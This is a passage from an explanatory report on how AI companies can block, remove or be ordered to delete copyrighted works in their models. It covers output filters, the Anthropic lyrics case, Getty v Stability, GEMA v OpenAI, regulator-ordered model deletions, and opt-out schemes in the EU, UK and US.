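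Match-blocking decoding can produce such an altered copy by itself. If the model has memorised the novel, the software makes it change the 50th word, after which the model may return to the original text until the 100th. The result would be the novel with one word in 50 changed. Given the earlier results on near-verbatim extraction, this is a realistic risk.

A check on the finished answer can instead measure what share of it comes from the listed work. If the software compares runs of five words, each changed word in the altered novel breaks five of every 40 runs, so 87.5% still match. In a 600-word review with one 60-word quotation, only about 9% match. A limit of 50% would separate the two and would also catch the lyric. But it would block an answer that gives a critic only a short quotation, and it would miss a paraphrase, a translation or an imitation of the author's style. Checking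 a complete answer also means making the user wait or withdrawing text already on the screen.

For pictures, the reference file can hold embeddings of the protected works, and the filter blocks outputs whose embeddings are too similar to them. A threshold that requires a very close match misses a character in a new pose, while a looser one blocks unrelated pictures of the same subject.

None of these comparisons can show whether a use is lawful, because the software compares only the words. The same 60 words may be fair in a review and infringing on a T-shirt. Bogen and colleagues call suppression methods "necessarily imperfect" partly because controlling what people later do with an output would mean anticipating a potentially infinite number of contexts.

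### The music publishers' agreement with Anthropic

The best-documented use of output blocking comes from a lawsuit that the music publishing companies of Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought against Anthropic in October 2023. The suit initially concerned 500 songs. In *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (2024), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said under oath that the company fine-tuned Claude on a principle against copyright infringement and, after the lawsuit began, improved its safeguards, with filters for the 500 songs. The public version redacts how those filters work.

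The publishers allege that Anthropic added guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). But Kaplan cites an exchange from two weeks before the lawsuit in which Claude declined to give the lyrics of "Chasing After You" and summarised them instead. This is good evidence that some safeguard existed, but weak evidence that it worked well. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that Claude reproduced the lyrics of all 499 songs now in the case, word for word or nearly so, when their investigators asked directly. They also obtained lyrics through dozens of indirect requests. These tests don't measure how often ordinary users received lyrics.

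The publishers asked the court to make Anthropic keep its guardrails while the case continued, and the company agreed. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its guardrails and apply similar ones to new models and products. The company may change them if this does not "materially diminish" their efficacy. The agreement sets no maximum error rate. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and either explain how it will fix the problem or state that it won't. The publishers can also go back to the judge.

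Music Business Worldwide reports that the court approved the agreement in January 2025. Universal said the agreement effectively acknowledged the merits of the publishers' claims about outputs, but its terms expressly exclude any admission of liability. The terms also leave open whether Anthropic may train future models on the lyrics.

Blocking outputs created a legal risk for Anthropic. In October 2025 Judge Eumi Lee let music publishers proceed with claims that the company was liable for its users' infringement, without making a final finding. Complete Music Update reported that she treated the guardrails as a sign that Anthropic knew what users were doing. The publishers dropped the claims in April 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

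The main dispute was still open at the end of October 2026, so the agreement's complaint procedure remained available. At a hearing on 21 October, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). On 30 October she complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Anyone designing a filter needs the same answers, because a filter that blocks complete lyrics may let through a mixture of several songs. Sony and Warner have filed their own lawsuit over both training and outputs (Fortune, 2026).

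### Characters in Sora

OpenAI's video generator Sora shows how quickly a company can change a blocking policy. When Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025, users could make videos with copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*). Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the resulting videos would infringe copyright.

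In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses. Gamereactor's *Sam Altman reveals "more granular control" for IP owners* quotes him as saying that owners wanted to specify how their characters could be used, "including not at all". This moved the default towards asking permission first, but Altman offered control over what Sora generated, not the removal of characters from its weights.

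The policy no longer matters much in practice. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says that the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and gives 24 September as the API's closing date. A deal to license more than 200 Disney characters also ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A company's promise to block a character covers only the products it chooses to apply it to, so OpenAI would have to decide again for another video generator.

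### Whether blocking is enough

If a songwriter objects that a chatbot gives away her lyrics, a good filter may help her more than retraining would. It protects her in the product people use now, regardless of where the model learned the words. Kaplan pointed out that lyrics can appear anywhere on the internet, which makes it hard to exclude them from training. A filter needs only one reference copy of each song. It can also block exact completions that the model still produces after retraining.

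Both sides in the Anthropic case accept that Claude should not recite the lyrics. The publishers quote the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as testifying that AI models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. But the publishers also object that Claude writes new lyrics that compete with theirs. For example, an advertiser could use Claude to write a jingle instead of paying a songwriter whose work helped train Claude. A matching filter can't prevent this, because the new jingle matches nothing on the list.

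Anthropic replies that training on the lyrics is fair use, and quotes Universal telling investors in March 2026 that it saw no sign that AI's dilution of royalties was a material issue. Kaplan called the 500 songs an infinitesimal part of the data. The publishers answer that if Anthropic doesn't need their lyrics, it can stop training on them. Their argument is stronger for a whole catalogue than for one song. Kaplan wrote that lyrics can help a model understand metaphor and other figurative language, so lyrics as a group have some value to Anthropic. But a model retrained without one particular song would still write jingles that are almost as good. For one songwriter, the main problem that blocking leaves unresolved is that nobody asked her permission to use her song.

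Kaplan wrote that removing texts after training "would, at a minimum, require retraining the model", and he did not present the filters as removal. His statement is correct if removal means exact unlearning, and it explains why a company might offer blocking instead.

Blocking is much weaker when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the prompt check, the system prompt, match-blocking decoding or the reference file, because all of these are separate from the weights. Only the trained refusals come with the download, and further fine-tuning can weaken them. Even if Meta added a perfect lyrics and book filter to its own chatbot, people could still extract *Harry Potter* from every downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 70B.

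## What courts and regulators can order

A court that rules for an author can choose among several remedies, most of which leave the model's weights unchanged. It does not have to order the company to remove her novel from the weights.

The simplest remedy a court can order is damages. In the United States, an owner who registered the copyright in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Retraining a 70-billion-weight model could cost roughly $9 million, far more than the highest award for one novel, so a company that had to choose between the two would pay the damages.

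The two sides can also agree on a licence, which lets the company keep using the work for a fee. The licence's scope matters because permission to show pictures to users is different from permission to train on them. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes a display agreement that Getty Images, which sells photographs, announced with OpenAI in June 2026.

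An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge could order a company to delete a dataset, block certain outputs, or withdraw a model until the company has retrained it without the work. The most drastic remedy is model disgorgement, an order to delete a model because of the data its developer used to train it.

US judges do not grant permanent injunctions automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court required a winning plaintiff to show that money would not be enough and that the balance of hardships favours an injunction. A company that says it cannot remove a work is therefore also arguing that an injunction would cause it hardship.

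### The US law on destroying infringing articles

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 503), which dates from a time of printing plates and film negatives, lets a judge impound copies that the copyright owner says are infringing while a case is pending. In a final judgment, the judge may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of plates, moulds, masters and other articles that could be used to make such copies.

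*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction, under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, of all GPT and other large language models and training sets that incorporate its works. The case was still pending in November 2026, and the court had not ruled on that request.

The training sets are the easier target because they contain the articles. To get an order covering the weights, the newspaper could argue that a model that has memorised an article is a copy of it, or that the model resembles a printing plate because people can use it to make copies. But a printing plate has little use except to print the infringing page, while nearly everything a language model produces is unrelated to the newspaper.

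Both arguments also require an infringement. If the court decides that training was fair use, the copies made during training were lawful, and the newspaper would have to base its claim on the models' outputs. Even if the newspaper wins, the word "may" means the judge can refuse to order destruction. "Other reasonable disposition" might cover a milder remedy, such as deleting the dataset but keeping the model behind a filter.

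### Why it matters whether the weights are a copy

If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, a company makes another copy each time it puts the weights on a new server, and so does anyone who downloads them. Infringement can then continue after training has ended and occur in countries where no training took place. If the weights contain no copy, the unlawful copying may have ended with the training run, and an author may have to sue in the country where the copying happened.

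In a 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office took the view that whether a model is a copy of a work it was trained on depends on the work. It reasoned that if a model can produce a near-copy of a training text that the user did not supply, the text must exist in some form in the weights. It saw a strong argument that copying those weights also copies the memorised works. On that view, Llama 3.1 70B is very probably a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but, based on the extraction results, probably not a copy of *Sandman Slim*. The Office's view does not bind the courts.

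In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled for Meta in Richard Kadrey's lawsuit, on the claim that training infringed the authors' copyrights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the judge did not analyse whether the model's weights were copies. He considered memorisation only as a risk to the market for the books, and found little proof of it.

Karla Ortiz and other artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in the US. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the court has postponed arguments on summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial, to 29 September 2027, more than five years after the first release of Stable Diffusion.

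### Getty Images v Stability AI

Two European courts addressed the question in November 2025. One was the English High Court, where Getty Images had accused Stability AI of scraping millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Most of the copyright claims were no longer before the court when Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) on 4 November.

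Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about infringing pictures because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because some generated pictures carried versions of its watermarks.

The remaining copyright claim was about importing. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model weights met this definition because Stability had to copy its photographs to make them. It did not argue that the weights contained the photographs.

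Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so downloading a model can count as importing it. But she held that an article must contain a copy at some point to be an infringing copy. She relied on a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy only for that moment. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy of Getty's works.

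She also accepted one expert's calculation that the model could not have stored every picture, because the training dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the weights of the early versions fitted into a 3.44-gigabyte file. But the calculation is weak evidence about any single picture. The dataset had more than five billion images, averaging about 40 kilobytes each, and the weights file has room for thousands of that size. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images, but Getty offered no evidence that any of its own photographs were among them.

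The ruling is therefore strong authority against a claim that training on copied works is enough to make a model an infringing copy. It is much weaker against an artist who can extract her own picture from the weights, because nobody argued that case before the judge.

On 16 December 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith let Getty appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, calling the point of law novel and important. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Her reading of the law stands unless that court overturns it.

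A win for Getty would still have limited effect. Smith found that people who use Stable Diffusion through Stability's own website import nothing, because the model stays on servers abroad, so only downloads would count. She accepted that there had been many downloads in the United Kingdom, perhaps millions. Stability had retired every version in the case by December 2025, so an order to destroy its copies would do the company little harm, and it would not reach the copies already on other people's computers.

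### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion on different facts. GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

The Munich court decided that the lyrics were in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, "reproducibly fixed in the models" in Taylor Wessing's translation. It did not need to decide exactly how memorisation works. The court found two acts of copying, one in the model and another in the answers to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

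German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. According to the headnotes of the published judgment in LG München I (2025), this exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a dataset but not the training of the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the model's answers. A user who provokes a model into reproducing a text may become responsible instead, but a simple request is not enough.

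GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information, and damages in an amount still to be set. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes an order that OpenAI stop reproducing the lyrics and stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A perfect output filter would keep the lyrics out of the model's answers but leave them in the weights. OpenAI could perhaps comply with the storage order by moving the weights to servers in another country, without changing them.

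According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that a developer cannot easily take training data out of a finished model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences, or retraining for future versions. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models at issue, with newer ones. It has also appealed, and the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

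The conflict between the Munich and London rulings is narrower than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests in presenting them as direct opposites. GEMA showed that its lyrics came out of the model, while Getty never claimed that its photographs did. The courts seem to differ on what storage means. In London, Smith treated a model that has learned patterns as one that stores nothing, while the Munich judges cared only whether the text could be recovered. An English case about a memorised work would test how far they disagree.

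The Munich court went further in LG München I (2026), its 31 July judgment against Suno, a US company whose software generates music. The case involved six sample songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail but still hold a recognisable picture or recording. They applied US fair use law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that it did not protect Suno.

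The order forbids Suno from copying the songs to train a music model in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish it in a national newspaper at Suno's expense, according to the text published by Gesetze Bayern (2026), Bavaria's online law collection. The order concerns the songs and does not require Suno to destroy the whole model, which is its main product.

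The EU's highest court may settle some of this for all member states. In November 2026 one of its advisers suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, and it concerns outputs, which a company can address without changing the model's weights.

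### Models that regulators and courts did have deleted

Deletion can be simple when a work's influence sits in a separate file, as in a Chinese case over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A user of an image-generation platform had trained a LoRA on pictures of the character. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that works alongside a much larger image model. Other users could load this one to make their own Ultraman pictures.

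The company that held the Chinese rights sued the platform. In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement. The court ordered the platform to stop, which meant taking down the Ultraman add-on, and to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,000). A higher court in Hangzhou upheld the ruling that December. The large image model stayed in use, and it may have learned something about Ultraman from its own training data.

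The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models in several settlements over misused personal data.

| Company and year | What the models came from | What the company had to delete | Could it do without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos that people stored in its app, used for facial recognition | Photos from closed accounts, face data it lacked consent to use, and the models it had built with users' photos | Yes; it had closed the app and said it had a newer model built without those photos |
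| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | Data from children who used its diet app Kurbo without their parents' consent | The data and any models or algorithms built with it | Yes; the app was a small part of its business |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Pictures of shoppers, used to look for suspected shoplifters | The pictures and any models or algorithms built with them | Yes; the pharmacy chain had stopped using the system in 2020 |

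Rohit Chopra, then a member of the Commission, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". An author could make the same argument about a model trained on their novel, but the precedents are weak support for deleting a large chatbot. The orders rest on privacy and consumer law, the companies agreed to them, and none of the models was a general-purpose system that other businesses depended on. The orders do show that US regulators consider it possible to order a company to give up a model.

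### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest copyright settlement over AI did not require Anthropic to change its models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a lawsuit by authors that training the company's language models on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. The library held more than 7 million pirated copies, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

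The settlement covers about 480,000 works and pays roughly $3,000 for each before lawyers' fees. Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with its copies of them. It does not have to delete or retrain any model, including Claude, which was large and hard to replace, because Alsup ruled that the library infringed copyright and the training did not.

Mills calls the payment a new ceiling for AI copyright claims. But a settlement binds only the people in it, and statutory damages of $150,000 for each of those works would have come to about $72 billion. That risk gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle even after it had won on training. The settlement compensated authors but did not require Anthropic to remove anything Claude may have learned from their books.

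### Unlawfully trained models under EU privacy law

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The opinion lists measures a regulator can take when a developer has used personal data unlawfully to build a model. These include a fine, a temporary limit on using the data, and an order to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

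As in the copyright cases, much depends on what the weights still contain. The Board regards a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, taking into account the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model unlawfully but made it anonymous before putting it into use, the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of using it, though it may if personal data remains. The Board also expects a company that buys someone else's model to check how the developer trained it.

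The opinion is guidance about personal data and does not concern any particular model, so there was no model to replace. It does not exempt large models, although a regulator would consider their cost when judging whether a measure is proportionate. A novelist could use the opinion if a model outputs details of her private life, but it gives her no claim over her plot or prose.

### Whether destroying a model is proportionate

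Suppose a court finds that a company infringed Kadrey's copyright by training a 70-billion-weight model on *Sandman Slim*, and he asks for the model to be destroyed. The company would point out that one novel is a tiny part of the training data. Destroying the model would waste a costly training run, disrupt the customers who use it, and discard what it learned from works that were used with permission or were out of copyright. Kadrey would also gain very little, since a model retrained without the novel would write fantasy almost as well.

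This argument is convincing for one work that nobody can extract, but it gets weaker as the number of works grows. Each book is a tiny share of the data partly because the company copied so many others, and the company could give every author in Books3 the same reply. If a court considers their claims together, it should compare the cost of retraining with the whole collection. One retraining run for 10,000 authors would cost about $900 per author, less than a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay per book.

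Authors can also object that limiting the remedy when removal is harder rewards the infringer. A company that kept disputed novels in a removable expert, as FlexOlmo's design allows, could easily obey an order to delete it. A competitor that trained all its weights on the same novels could argue that removal would be too burdensome and keep its model unchanged. Developers would then have a legal reason to avoid designs that make removal possible.

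This objection is a good reason not to let an infringer profit from the difficulty, but destroying the model is only one way to prevent that. A court could set damages well above the price of a licence, so that copying without permission costs more than getting it. Damages still amount to a forced sale, though, for an author who would have refused at any price. To address this, a judge could order the company to block the novel's text at once, leave the book out of its next model, and retire the old model by a fixed date. This would cost far less than immediate destruction.

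Courts face a similar choice when someone builds a house partly on a neighbour's land. They often award money instead of ordering demolition if the strip is narrow and the mistake was honest, but are much less forgiving of a builder who knew where the boundary was. What a developer knew about its training data could matter in the same way. In the Getty case, Smith found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that its training pictures came from the internet without their owners' consent. Its staff had discussed the likely complaints in an internal chat in June 2022, about two months before Stable Diffusion's public release.

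## What an opt-out made after training can achieve

Few authors will get a court order against an AI company. Most can only send an opt-out and wait, possibly for years. According to Newton-Rex, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023, opened it to all developers that July, and still offered it in November 2024. A novelist who opted out on 1 September 2022 would have seen OpenAI release the model six months later and keep offering it for at least another 20 months.

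She had no way to refuse. OpenAI didn't announce GPTBot, the crawler that websites can block, until August 2023, a year after it finished training GPT-4.

### One request, model by model

An opt-out request doesn't change the weights of a model already in service. The company could start blocking long quotations from the novel within days, but everything else the model learned from it remains until the company retires the model. Fine-tuned versions start from the same weights, so the novel's influence lasts until the company replaces them all with a model trained from scratch.

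The company may be partway through training that model when the request arrives. Starting again would waste the computation done so far, worth about $4.5 million if the $9 million run described earlier is half finished. Deleting the novel from the remaining data would be much cheaper. If the software has scattered the novel's 32 blocks at random over a single pass, a half-finished run has trained on 16 of them on average, and the company could skip the rest. This would reduce how much of the book the model might recite, but it would not satisfy an author who objects to any training. Newton-Rex assumes that an owner who misses the start of a run has to wait for the next one, which may be a year or more away.

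The company can leave the novel out completely only when it next trains a model from scratch, and only if it also deletes the copies it already holds. Blocking a crawler stops it from collecting a page again but does not delete the copies it has already made. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises a public consultation, records that many developers wanted opt-outs to apply only when they acquire data. OpenAI warned that if owners could object later, each training run would need a new legal review, in "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".

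That is a strong objection to making every request take effect at once, but a much weaker one to checking the stored data once before each training run, when developers are filtering it anyway. With a published cut-off date, authors would also know which model their request will affect. If opt-outs apply only when a developer acquires data, a company could keep using a novel it collected in 2021 in every model it trains.

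An opt-out does not affect copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. The company can take down its download page, which prevents some new copies, but anyone who has the file can keep running it, fine-tune it and pass it on.

The novel may also influence later models through synthetic data, which is text generated by the old model. Newton-Rex wrote in 2024 that no opt-out scheme had led a company to recreate its synthetic data from scratch. For one novel this probably matters little, unless the old model recited passages that ended up in the new training text. The company can search for those passages as it would for any other copy. It can't search the data of other companies that trained on the old model's answers, and the author's request does not bind those companies.

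### Opt-out signals

Website owners mostly opt out through robots.txt. To block only AI crawlers, an owner has to add an entry whenever a company launches a new one. Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, so blocking them can make a writer harder to find online.

An owner can put the refusal in a file's metadata instead, but the social network X strips some metadata from uploaded pictures, and plain text can't carry metadata. Newton-Rex also points to smart glasses, since Meta has confirmed that it may train on what its glasses capture. If a visitor's glasses capture a painting in a gallery, the picture has none of the painter's metadata, and blocking crawlers from a website wouldn't have kept it out of training.

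A public registry would be more useful for a work already in a dataset, because a developer could search its stored data for every listed work before each training run. Those searches would still miss altered copies. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, proposes an EU registry and a common standard for opt-outs. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, gives the technology industry's view that requiring companies to adopt ineffective opt-out tools would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive.

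### The Stable Diffusion 3 opt-out

In December 2022 the start-up Spawning announced that Stability AI would take artists' opt-outs into account when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Spawning's website, Have I Been Trained, let artists search for their pictures in LAION, the dataset of more than two billion images used for Stable Diffusion. Artists had until 3 March 2023 to opt out. Spawning then reported that 80 million artworks had been opted out, about 3% of the dataset, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

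Only a little over 40,000 requests came directly through the website, or about one for every 2,000 of the 80 million pictures. Nearly all the rest of the pictures came through platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock, which passed on their members' choices or excluded pictures by default, so the total is not a count of artists' individual decisions. It also does not show what Stable Diffusion 3 learned, because it counts pictures that Stability AI was supposed to leave out. Copies that other people had posted elsewhere may have stayed in the data.

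The opt-out did not affect earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had already trained on LAION pictures and whose weights it had published. The company had retired the versions at issue in the Getty case by December 2025, two years and nine months after Spawning's deadline. Even a model trained without an illustrator's pictures gives her limited protection, because users can fine-tune it on a few of them to imitate her style.

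The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such schemes make artists do unpaid work for developers (*Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, AI as Normal Technology). Artists had to upload their pictures one at a time and mark each match. At one minute per picture and $15 an hour, opting out 100 million pictures would take $25 million worth of artists' time, about a quarter of what Stability AI had raised from investors.

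That estimate is for a scheme in which individuals do all the work themselves. At the same rate, the 40,000 or so direct requests took about 670 hours, worth roughly $10,000. The actual burden was small mainly because few artists made requests themselves and platforms handled the rest. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point that artists need organisations to act for them. An illustrator who belonged to no such platform had to find the website, learn how it worked and finish before the deadline.

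### Whether EU law reaches back

In the EU, an opt-out can determine whether training was lawful. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. Article 4(3) removes that permission if the owner has expressly reserved the right to make such copies. For works online, the reservation must be in a form that software can read.

The directive does not specify what happens if an author opts out after the copying. Alina Trapova of University College London listed this among the unsettled issues in her response to the UK consultation. The most natural reading is that the opt-out must be in place when the developer makes a copy, so a late opt-out would not make earlier copies unlawful. But a new training run involves new copying, and an author could argue that the developer must respect any opt-out made by then. The developer might reply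 that Article 4(2) lets it keep copies for as long as it needs them for text and data mining.

Authors who reserved their rights too late may have another argument if the developer used a pirated copy, because the Article 4 exception covers only works the developer had lawful access to. Books3 came from an unauthorised source, so a developer that trained on it in the EU would have trouble relying on the exception for *Sandman Slim*, whether or not Kadrey had opted out.

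Courts have not settled whether the exception covers training generative models. The Munich court in the GEMA case held that it covers assembling a dataset but not training. On 3 November 2026, in a case between a Hungarian publisher and Google, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, said that the exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

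Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions in this case, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI before the same court.

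If the court adopts Munich's reading, developers generally need permission to train in the EU, and an author loses nothing by not opting out in time. If it follows Szpunar, an author who opts out late has probably lost any claim over training before the opt-out, unless the developer lacked lawful access to the work.

### The AI Act and older models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. They must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

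BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies do not have to retrain those older models or make them unlearn data where this is not possible for past actions, or where information about the training data is missing or would be too burdensome to retrieve. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that companies must disclose and justify any missing information.

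This gives a company a legal reason to describe removal as impossible. A developer that still has its data can usually retrain without the work, so a regulator should ask whether "impossible" means that the company cannot remove the work or that removal would cost too much. The guidelines also favor companies that kept poor records, although the duty to justify the gaps limits this advantage somewhat.

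The copyright chapter of the Act's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, is mostly about how they collect data. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other recognised signals and will not get round paywalls. They also promise to reduce the risk of infringing outputs and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. A novelist could use that contact to report a chatbot that recites her book, but signatories do not promise to remove the book from a finished model.

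These rules may change. The European Parliament called for new ones in March 2026, as Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports. The Commission then gave rights holders and AI companies until 3 November to comment on possible measures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

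### The UK drops its opt-out plan

In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception much like Article 4, with an opt-out for owners. Only 3% of the 11,520 responses to its consultation supported the plan. In March 2026 the government announced that this was no longer its preferred option and left the law unchanged while it gathered more evidence.

Rights holders and developers disagreed sharply in the consultation about late requests. The Alliance for IP, which represents rights holders, wanted a reservation to apply "irrespective of when, where and how" someone might copy the work. Many developers wanted it to apply only through specific signals at the moment of collection. Several developers of large models opposed the plan because they thought the exception would have little practical effect if opting out became easy, presumably because so many owners would do it. A scheme that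 leaves developers enough data may therefore depend on many owners failing to opt out.

Little had followed by the autumn. In August, responding to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it would look at best practice on disclosing training data as part of a wider review of creators' control over their work. In October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked when that review would appear and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also noted that the government had yet to set out any regulatory action.

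When Britain dropped its plan for an AI copyright exemption with an opt-out, British novelists whose books were already in a model kept whatever claim they had. The decision did not give them a way to get their books out, and most large models are trained abroad. Australia may now try a similar opt-out, according to a leaked plan described in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

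### No statutory opt-out in the United States

Under US copyright law, the legality of training does not depend on an opt-out. A company may train on a novel over the author's objection if the training is fair use, and otherwise needs her permission even if she never objected. Her opt-out therefore matters mainly because the company has promised to honour it.

Rights holders told the U.S. Copyright Office that an opt-out law would burden them and be useless once training was over. Supporters argued that people might share their work more freely if they could keep it out of training.

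The Office sided with the rights holders on the principle, concluding that an opt-out requirement conflicts with the basic copyright rule that anyone who wants to use a work in a way the law reserves to its owner must ask first. The Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing organisation, quotes the passage. The conclusion does not settle whether training is such a use, which depends on fair use. The Office published the report in May 2025 as a pre-publication version, and Congress has not acted on it.

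### Whether late opt-outs excuse past use

Newton-Rex argues that introducing an opt-out "implicitly exonerates historical infringements". A company trains on millions of works, releases a product, and then lets the owners of those works opt out of the next one. The company keeps the benefit of the earlier training, and owners who do nothing appear to have agreed.

This argument is too broad as a description of the law. A voluntary scheme does not cancel an author's claim unless she signs it away, and authors won $1.5 billion from Anthropic over pirated copies of their books. But the argument applies to a new statutory exception that also covers past training, because an author who had no chance to opt out would then lose her claim. It is also convincing about public opinion, since a company can point to its opt-out page whenever someone asks about consent.

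Newton-Rex supports his case with figures on how few people opt out. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. Yet in a survey of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI companies should have to ask permission. He concludes that most people don't know they can opt out. The gap doesn't prove his explanation, because some AudioSparx members may have wanted the deal, but it does show that a company shouldn't treat silence as consent.

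Developers have a reasonable case for applying opt-outs to future models, since they replace their models regularly and can easily leave a file out of a planned training run. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out as a compromise that spares developers from licensing every item while leaving owners some control. Biga adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces. This is more reassuring to a fantasy novelist worried about copying than to one worried about competition, because a new fantasy novel generated by a model may not infringe any copyright.

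The compromise is fairest to people who have not yet published. They can attach an opt-out signal to a new work from the start, though copies may not carry it. Someone whose twenty-year-old novel is already in several models gets much less from the compromise, because the company offering to leave the novel out of future training has already trained on it.

### Other policies for works already in a model

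Several other policies could do more for her. The table compares what each would give a novelist whose book is already in a model.

| Policy | The existing model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission first | She may have a claim for past infringement, but the weights stay the same | The company must ask before it trains on the book again |
| Payment for past use | She gets money, and the company keeps the model | She has no control unless the scheme also covers future training |
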